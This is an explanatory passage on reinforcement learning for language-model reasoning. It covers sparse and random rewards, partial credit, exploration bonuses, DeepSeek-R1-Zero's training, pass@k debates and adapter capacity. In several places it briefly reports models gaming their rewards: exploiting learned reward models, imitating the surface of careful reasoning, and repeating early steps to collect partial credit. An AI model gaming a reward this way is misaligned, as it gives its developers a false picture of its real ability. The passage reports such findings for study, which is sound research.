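A developer can also look for problems that the model already solves sometimes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with a route-finding task. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped network, whose branches lead out from a centre, and the model must give the route from the centre to the end of a named branch. With ten branches of ten points each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, and RL with a right-or-wrong reward taught it nothing.

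Three more elaborate methods also failed. One, VinePPO, estimates the value of each reasoning step by sampling several continuations from it and counting how many succeed. None succeeded, so the estimate for every step was zero. Another took its step values from a stronger model that could solve the task. About half the steps got scores that looked useful, but the model being trained degenerated into repeating characters. The third trained the model to succeed at least once in several attempts, which also gave no useful signal when every attempt failed.

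Prakash and Buvanesh then made half the training problems easier, with five branches of five points, without changing the RL method. The model learned these and went on to solve about 85% of the hard ones. Very easy problems with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which is not enough when there are ten. But mixing all the difficulty levels worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which level is right. The researchers suggest that the medium problems taught reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end, going back and trying the next. They tested only one small model on one artificial task.

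### Partial credit when there are many ways to be right

Prakash and Buvanesh's results also show that some rewards for intermediate steps are sparse in practice. If the credit for a step depends on how often the model goes on to succeed, a model that never succeeds gets no credit for any step. The alternative is to judge the step itself, which requires some idea of what progress looks like.

Xiang and colleagues used the human solutions to rate the model's attempts, instead of as text to copy. A judge compared each attempt with the human solution and rated its progress from 1 to 5, while the model being trained saw only the problem. A second stage of training used a right-or-wrong reward. The final model solved 63.4% of AIME 2026 problems when the judge had rated partial solutions at several points, 61.7% when it had rated only the whole attempt, and 58.8% when both stages used a right-or-wrong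 reward. On a set of olympiad problems, rating at several points made almost no difference, with 35.7% solved against 35.3% when the judge had rated only the whole attempt.

The judge depended heavily on the human reference solutions. The researchers measured its error as the average of how often it passed wrong answers and how often it failed right ones, so guessing would give about 50%. On mathematics, the error was 17.8% with the correct reference solution, 39.2% without one, and 50.4% with the solution to a different problem. The method therefore needs a worked solution to every training problem, so it can't be used on problems nobody has solved.

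Even a good reference shows only one way to the answer. A response that takes another valid route may contain few of the same steps, and a model that copies the opening steps may be unable to continue from them. This is especially clear in programming, where correct programs for the same task can look quite different and half a program may not run at all. In a larger experiment by Xiang and colleagues, partial credit raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a coding benchmark from 36.5% to 41.9%, but running the code and rewarding success raised it to 55.0%.

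Developers can instead train a process reward model on examples of good and bad steps. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the main sources of these examples: people can label every step, which is expensive, or software can label a step by how many sampled continuations reach the right answer, which is cheaper but often less accurate. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also warn that step rewards can teach a model to imitate the surface of careful reasoning, for instance by adding logical connectives, without reasoning carefully. Clay and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem even with one question and five handmade milestones. They deducted points for solutions that went in circles, because models often collect partial credit by repeating early steps.

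### Paying for variety

Partial credit rewards responses for being nearer the target. An exploration bonus rewards them for being different:

total reward = task reward + λ × novelty

The constant λ sets how much novelty adds to the reward. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which a language model sorts the responses to a prompt by their general strategy. In a group of eight, a response with a unique strategy gets a novelty score of 1. If four responses share a strategy, each gets 0.14, and if all eight share one, each gets 0. The responses can have different rewards even when every answer is wrong, so training can still encourage unusual strategies.

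λ is hard to choose. A wrong response gets a positive advantage only if its novelty exceeds the average by more than p/λ, where p is the success rate. With λ = 0.5, this becomes impossible once the model is right more than half the time. A larger λ keeps exploration going but may reward novelty more than correctness. The definition of novelty matters too. Yang and colleagues point out that if unlikely tokens count as novel, a model can get the bonus by writing nonsense.

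Orney and colleagues propose scoring sets of responses by their average reward multiplied by the share of distinct strategies. A set of four with two correct answers and three strategies scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. A wrong response can therefore earn credit by adding a new strategy to a set that contains correct ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems. For much of the run, models trained with either this method or the simple bonus found at least one correct answer to more of the training problems than a model trained with plain GRPO. On test problems, the set-based method raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in several attempts by up to 20%.

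But a set with no correct answers scores zero however varied it is, so this method preserves variety in a model that sometimes succeeds, but it cannot produce the first success. The same is true of training on the best score among K responses when the reward is right-or-wrong, because the best score among K failures is zero. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of training as an alternative to bonuses that need careful tuning.

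### Random rewards

All these remedies try to make the reward more informative or successes more common. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Surprisingly, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

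The effect was largely confined to Qwen models. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. As with the constant reward in the translation experiments, the average update is zero, so something must keep the individual updates from cancelling out.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the clipping that GRPO inherits from PPO. With a typical limit of 20%, clipping stops reinforcing a token with a probability of 0.01 once it passes 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Training therefore favours what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included writing code to work through problems, which was associated with higher accuracy. Interconnects' *Reinforcement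 learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of such responses rose from about 65% to over 90%.

Clay and colleagues give more weight to the choice of prompts. A model samples its likely responses most often, so they receive most of the random rewards. If all the prompts are mathematics problems and the likely answers are right, the model becomes more certain of right answers, but if the prompts cover everything, random rewards reinforce all kinds of arbitrary behaviour and the model's choices become more erratic. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts and reproduced the gains. When they used 10,000 prompts from ordinary chats instead, the model's score on the MATH benchmark hardly improved, and its score on problems from another competition, the AMC, fell.

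Their results with OLMo 3 fit this account less well. With 10,000 mixed prompts, the model's scores collapsed on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. With 100 mathematics prompts, the damage was confined to mathematics, where accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 86% to about 32%. Clay and colleagues think the training made OLMo more certain of poor reasoning and Qwen more certain of good reasoning. But a model that gets 86% of such problems right already gives most of its probability to correct answers, so on their account one might have expected a gain. The training problems may have been harder than the test. The two sets of prompts differed in size as well as breadth, and the model was trained on each of the 100 prompts many more times than on each of the 10,000.

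Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama 3.1 8B. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the Qwen model, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of problems, against 3.8% for Llama. On a new benchmark that Qwen could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

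Memorisation cannot account for every case, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards could improve OLMo 2 models from partway through their original training on newly generated arithmetic problems. The prompt mattered even when it contained no problem to solve. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. These best runs are far from typical. In another experiment, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points.

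## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: learning to reason from scored answers

Most of the models in the exploration experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and some learned only a single sentence or problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already used the same kind of reward on a much larger scale. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve mathematics and programming problems through RL, with no SFT beforehand.

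According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek instructed the model in every prompt to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. DeepSeek left out advice on how to reason, such as an instruction to check the work, to see what the training would produce without it. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million responses in total. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs and would have cost about $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the pre-training of the base model.

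Two fixed rules scored each response. One checked the answer by comparing it with a known result or running tests on a program, and the other checked that the reasoning was between the markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it had found them prone to reward hacking in long training runs. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and software could check all the answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

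### The clipped objective

As in any GRPO run, a response's advantage A depended on how its reward compared with the rewards of the other responses to the same question. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at once and trained on them in 16 batches of 512. By the last batch, training had already changed the model 15 times since the model wrote those responses. The objective therefore contains the ratio

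ρ = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

where π_old is the model that wrote the response and π is the current one. For each response, training maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − βD

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a correct response has an advantage of 1.73. While ρ is below 1.2, making the response more likely raises the objective. Above 1.2, the clipped term stays at 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.08, so its gradient is zero and the advantage no longer raises the response's probability. For a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58, making the response less likely raises the objective only until ρ falls to 0.8.

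The min matters when earlier updates have moved a response's probability in the wrong direction. If they have made the correct response less likely, with ρ at 0.7, the clipped term is constant at 0.8 × 1.73 and alone would give no gradient. The min selects the smaller value, 0.7 × 1.73, which rises with ρ, so training can make the response more likely again. DeepSeek found that a wide clipping range improved GRPO's results, which fits the earlier observation that a narrow range mainly limits how much unlikely text can gain in probability.

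The last term, D, estimates the KL divergence from a reference model using a single response:

D = π_ref / π − log( π_ref / π ) − 1

Averaged over the model's own responses, the first part equals 1 and cancels the −1, leaving the KL divergence. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how far the model could move in each 400 steps but not how far it could move from the base model overall. PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, and DeepSeek suggests that this discourages long responses because the penalties add up.

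### Longer answers and self-checking

On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the first preprint). The competition took place before the base model's training data ended, so DeepSeek removed passages that matched the test questions, but it acknowledges that paraphrases may have remained. Memorisation is unlikely to explain much of the result, though, since DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems, which came out after its training.

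During training, the responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted ten words that often go with checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many at the end as at the start. Longer responses contain more of most words, so the count does not show that checking took up a larger share of the text. The rise in "wait" was more distinctive, since the word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. DeepSeek never rewarded length or checking, but raising the limit probably allowed more of both.

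Scoring the final answer can reinforce checking even though the score doesn't directly reward it. If responses that recheck a doubtful step are right 50% of the time and the others 40%, the first kind has the higher average advantage, so training makes it more common. This requires that the model already check its work occasionally. DeepSeek-V3-Base had probably seen many worked solutions in pre-training, and DeepSeek notes that its web data included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. So only the post-training of R1-Zero was free of demonstrations.

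To test whether a model needed exposure to the output of reasoning models, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. The RL-trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for a version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. Copying o1's reasoning was therefore probably not essential, although the base model had trained on a great deal of mathematics. In earlier attempts with two other small models, responses grew longer but became repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

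### What the reward left out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. The reward didn't discourage this, because a correct answer earned the same score whatever language the reasoning was in. DeepSeek thinks the model mixed languages because its base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model with an extra reward for keeping to one language, the mixing stopped, but the model's score on a coding benchmark dropped slightly.

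DeepSeek wanted a product that people would find pleasant to use, so for R1 it brought demonstrations back. It trained R1 in four stages:

1. SFT of the base model on thousands of solutions. R1-Zero wrote many of them, DeepSeek kept the correct ones, and people and another model rewrote them in a readable first-person style.
2. RL with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language.
3. SFT of the original base model on about 600,000 correct and readable solutions from the stage 2 model, together with about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions.
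4. RL with fixed checks for reasoning questions and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table shows scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, IF-Eval measures how often a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's responses to those of a reference model.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 (SFT) | Stage 2 (RL) | Stage 3 (SFT) | Stage 4 (RL): R1 |
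|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 is far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and writing responses that a judge prefers, but hardly better on AIME and clearly worse on the Chinese olympiad. Most of the gain on IF-Eval came from the first demonstrations, while the largest gain on AlpacaEval came in the last stage, where learned reward models scored the general responses. On tasks without a reliable score, DeepSeek limited RL to hundreds of steps, because with longer training the model would learn to exploit the reward model.

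Neither the answer reward nor the format reward penalised unnecessary reasoning, and R1 still produces a lot of it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) found that R1 often returns to approaches it has already examined. On mathematics problems, R1 did best within a certain range of reasoning lengths and was substantially less accurate when it reasoned for longer.

### Imitating R1 on a smaller model

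DeepSeek compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, a base model about a twentieth of R1's size. It trained one copy with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions, and another with only SFT on the 800,000 examples from stage 3.

| Test | RL on the 32B model | SFT on R1's training examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
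| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitation did better on every test, by a wide margin on AIME and in programming. But most of the examples the small model imitated came from a large model that had learned its reasoning through RL, so the comparison is between running RL on the small model and having it copy the results of RL on a large one. The large model started with better coverage, and the small model could learn from the large model's successes without having to find them itself. DeepSeek concludes that copying is the economical choice when a stronger model exists, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require larger base models and more RL.

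### Is imitation capped by its examples?

DeepSeek argues that training a model to reproduce human reasoning caps its performance at the level of the examples, and that human solutions often leave out reflection and verification. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue more broadly that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks but is unlikely by itself to take it beyond human ability, because human data doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. They expect further progress to come mainly from agents that learn from the results of their own actions.

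The complaint about human solutions is plausible. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, training a model to copy human solutions made it much less accurate. DeepSeek's base model, however, improved from 15.6% to 59.0% on AIME 2024 after being trained to copy a few thousand rewritten solutions. The models and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but the DeepSeek result shows that imitation can teach long, self-checking reasoning if the demonstrations contain it.

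A model trained by imitation can outperform the average person it imitates. Suppose many people each answer a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time, and their wrong answers are scattered. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 60%. If it samples from its probabilities, it does as well as they do, but if it always gives its most likely answer, it is right every time. This works only when people make different mistakes, because if most of them share a misconception, the misconception is the most likely answer.

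An imitator can also do better than the model it copies by copying only the good attempts. In the table of R1's stages, the stage 2 model scored 74.0 on AIME 2024. The base model trained on that model's correct solutions scored 78.1. It was also ahead on the Chinese olympiad, but slightly behind on MATH-500 (95.4 against 95.9). The extra training data in stage 3 may have contributed to the gains. The method mixes imitation and RL, since the solutions to copy were chosen by their scores.

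Neither method helps if no demonstration contains the right answer or the steps that lead to it. The limit on imitation therefore depends more on what the demonstrations contain than on how well the demonstrators do on average. RL may be similarly limited by what the starting model can sample.

### One attempt or many

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. If a single response is correct with probability p, then

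pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown. Researchers sample n responses, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and compute the share of all groups of k responses that include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four responses of which one is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

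Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With a large k, the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 99.4%. If RL raises the success rate to 90% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two, pass@1 rises to 72% and pass@256 falls to 80%.

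Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported roughly this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on six mathematics benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and also tested programming and mathematics with images. The RL models were ahead for small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

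On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce but do not teach it new ones. By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, k.

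They also tracked one run during training. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The first two columns of scores are for 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
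| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled, while pass@256 had hardly changed overall and had risen slightly on MATH-500. Five other RL algorithms also gave small differences in both directions. The decline was clearer by step 450, when pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test had fallen by about 5 points, or some 43 problems. Reduced variety in the RL model's outputs explains only part of this. When Yue and colleagues made its sampling as random as the base model's, it still fell short of the base model at large k.

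Some of their other evidence is weaker. To show that the RL model's solutions already existed in the base model, they measured the probability the base model assigned to those solutions, but on only two problems. The result may also have a simpler explanation, since one fairly short round of RL with a KL penalty or small updates leaves a model close to the base model.

### What success in 256 attempts measures

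Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion but not the pattern. (RLVR stands for RL with verifiable rewards.) They point out that if a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its pass@256 is already within about one part in a thousand trillion of 1. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. The training can also make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. Since most updates in ordinary RL come from problems the model already solves sometimes, pass@256 can fall overall even if the model also learns to solve some new problems.

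They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the same problems. Between passes 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but more problems became unsolvable. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's. Wrong answers scored −1, so even when all eight attempts failed, the update could presumably push the model away from those attempts.

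"Unsolvable" here means unsolved in 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, on average, will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, though very rarely, and the trained model may still occasionally solve some of the problems counted as lost.

For long solutions, it is hard to distinguish those a model rarely finds from those it cannot find. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that because the chance of completing a chain of steps is the product of the chances for each step, making existing steps more reliable can let a model reach solutions it previously could not. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail.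 If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, which the model can learn on shorter problems, it completes the solution 12% of the time without having learned any new steps.

Correct answers can also come from faulty reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for it by reading the solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, they judged that the base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could assess. But one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right.

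*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies to Yue and colleagues by scoring the reasoning separately from the answer. It concludes that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. This would be expected if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, for example 90% of the time rather than 20%, because rewarding only the answer would then favour sound reasoning on average. Reasoning could therefore improve while the pass@k score for answers stayed the same.

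Other studies support Yue and colleagues, at least for short training on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right after it. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the network's internal activity and found that RL changed which outputs were likely, but not how the network represented arithmetic errors.

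### Training in stages

Longer training alone doesn't seem to expand the range of problems a model can solve, since pass@256 fell as training continued in both runs described above. The choice of problems also matters. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that RL mostly improves reliability where a model already succeeds, but may produce new abilities on problems just beyond its reach.

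Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a training method around such problems. It has three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 responses to each problem and sort the problems by how long the first success takes.
2. Choose ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that it just fails to solve. Have a stronger model write solutions to them, and fine-tune on those.
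3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that is difficult but still includes some the model can solve.

The researchers repeated this three times with each of five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

This is a large gain from only about 20 demonstrations per round, but it does not show what RL can do alone. The stronger model supplied solutions that the learner had not found, which imitation does well, and RL may then have made the new methods reliable. The result supports combining RL and imitation more than it supports either side of the dispute.

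### Agents that use tools

In the mathematics tests, a model gives a single uninterrupted response, but an agent can act and use the result to choose its next action. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether the findings from mathematics also hold for agents. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and extended pass@k with a second variable, T, the number of rounds in which the agent may use the tool. A question such as "What is the nationality of the director of this film?" needs two searches, and the agent can't write the second until the first has returned the director's name, so more attempts with one search each can't replace a second round.

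One copy of the model learned by RL on 200 questions, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned by SFT on expert search sequences for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could search up to five times per attempt, except on the mathematics problems, where they had no search tool.

| Kind of problem | Starting model | SFT | RL |
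|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the RL model's lead over the starting model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do, but the two models differed on only a few problems. The RL model solved five that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The difference between the RL and SFT models is more convincing. The RL model solved nine problems that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

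Their explanation is also closer to that of Yue and colleagues than the headline suggests. They found that RL shifted probability towards strategies the starting model already had, and that the agent improved mainly in how it used the information it retrieved, rather than in what it searched for.

Another experiment shows that even a clear rise in pass@k need not be due to anything the model learned from the reward. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict what a simulated household, described in text, would look like after an action. They then tested it on household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. In a control run, they gave each prediction a random reward of 0 or 1. The table gives the results when the prompt listed the possible actions.

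| Training | Tasks completed, one attempt | Tasks completed, 64 attempts | Actions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward for accurate predictions | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% |
| Random reward | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% |

The random reward raised pass@64 by 31 points, slightly more than the real reward did, although it carried no information about the household. The real reward did better only when the model had few attempts. Before training, nearly two thirds of the model's actions failed, often because the simulator could not carry them out. The model also spent about a quarter of its steps repeating itself, a share that fell to 2% after training with the random reward. As in the experiments with random rewards in mathematics, training had strengthened or disrupted the model's existing habits in a way that happened to help.

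Pass@k therefore depends on output format as well as a model's knowledge and reasoning. An agent that knows how to heat an apple but writes its commands in the wrong format can fail 64 times in a row. To attribute a rise in pass@k to the content of a reward, researchers need to compare the trained model with one trained on a random reward, as well as with the starting model.

### Open mathematical problems

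In 2026, AI systems solved a number of mathematical problems that no person had solved. There were no solutions to copy, so post-trained models can clearly go beyond the answers in their training data. This supports part of Silver and Sutton's case, but it doesn't show that RL was responsible. The systems also had far more capable base models than the ones in these experiments, and probably a great deal of SFT. They may have made many attempts at each problem, and mathematicians may have guided them.

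To measure RL's contribution, researchers would have to give the same problems, tools and amount of compute to the base model, a version trained only with SFT, and the finished system. The base model seems very unlikely to write a long original proof in any practical number of attempts, but that alone would not refute Yue and colleagues, because RL might have either contributed new ideas or made familiar steps reliable enough to combine into a long proof. In a proof of 1,000 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing without a mistake from about 0.004% to 37%.

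## Reinforcement learning with a very small adapter: how much information a score carries

DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training, and the reward for each one indicated little more than whether its answer was right. A demonstration as long as one of those responses would have provided thousands of tokens to imitate. Researchers can study how much a model learns from these rewards by limiting how many weights training can change. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reports such experiments for both RL and SFT.

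### Training 3 million weights instead of 8 billion

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. Most of the weights sit in large matrices. For each matrix W, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, scaled by a constant γ:

W′ = W + γBA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. At rank r, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, and together they have 8,192 entries. Their product can still change every entry of W, but every row of the change must be a multiple of A. A higher rank allows more varied changes.

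The main RL experiments used the Llama 3.1 8B base model because Qwen's pre-training data included material meant to improve mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. The model received a reward for correct answers to grade-school and competition math problems. A rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters, less than 0.04% of the model. With the learning rate tuned separately for each method, it reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights (full training), within the noise of the runs. On a larger set of harder problems, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at almost the same pace with adapters of different ranks as with full training. With either method, the model also produced longer reasoning in which it backtracked and checked its work.

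Small adapters fell behind full training in SFT on large datasets. Thinking Machines Lab trained models for one pass over two collections of demonstrations, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. High-rank adapters matched full training. Low-rank adapters matched it at first and then improved more slowly, generally falling behind sooner the lower their rank. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters matched full training under SFT too, so the contrast with RL appears only when the dataset is large.

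An adapter's placement matters as well as its size. Adapters on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, did worse than similarly sized adapters on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Other researchers have also found small adapters sufficient for RL. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a study of LLaMA-7B in which PPO with an adapter matched or slightly outperformed full training on human preferences.

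### At most one bit per response

Schulman and colleagues had expected this result after estimating how much information the rewards could carry. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 responses to each of about 10,000 problems, so it received at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had nearly ten times that many parameters, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits in each. By the same count, R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its training.

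For SFT, the total loss during the first pass over a dataset gives an upper limit on the information needed to memorise it. The loss is typically around 1 bit per token, so the limit for 10,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would be about 10 million bits. A model can learn the general pattern in a dataset without memorising it, so it probably needs to store much less.

The length of a response does not raise the limit for RL, because the model wrote the response itself. The policy-gradient update for a response is

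advantage × ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor depends only on the response and the current model. It would be the same whatever the developer wanted to reward, so it reveals nothing about which responses are good. Any such information must come through the advantage. By the data-processing inequality, which also limited what a reward model could know about people's preferences,

information about the reward function in one update ≤ H(advantage)

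Here H is the entropy, the average information gained by learning a quantity's value. A quantity with two possible values has an entropy of at most 1 bit, and one with 32 possible values has at most 5 bits, regardless of model size or response length. With group baselines, each advantage also depends on the other responses' rewards, but 16 pass-or-fail results still carry at most 16 bits in total.

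The limit applies to policy gradients with a single score, not to RL in general. An agent that also learned to predict the results of its actions could take in much more information, because those results are text it did not write.

### Learning the answer or learning whether you were right

One bit is the most that a pass-or-fail result can carry, and it usually carries less. Suppose that a question has one right answer, to which the model gives probability p. If training reveals the answer, as SFT does, the model receives

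−log₂ p bits

Each halving of p adds one bit, because a less expected answer is more informative. If instead the model samples an answer and learns only whether it passed, it receives −log₂ p bits with probability p and −log₂(1 − p) bits with probability 1 − p. The average is the entropy of the result:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of giving the right answer (p) | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass-or-fail result |
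|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

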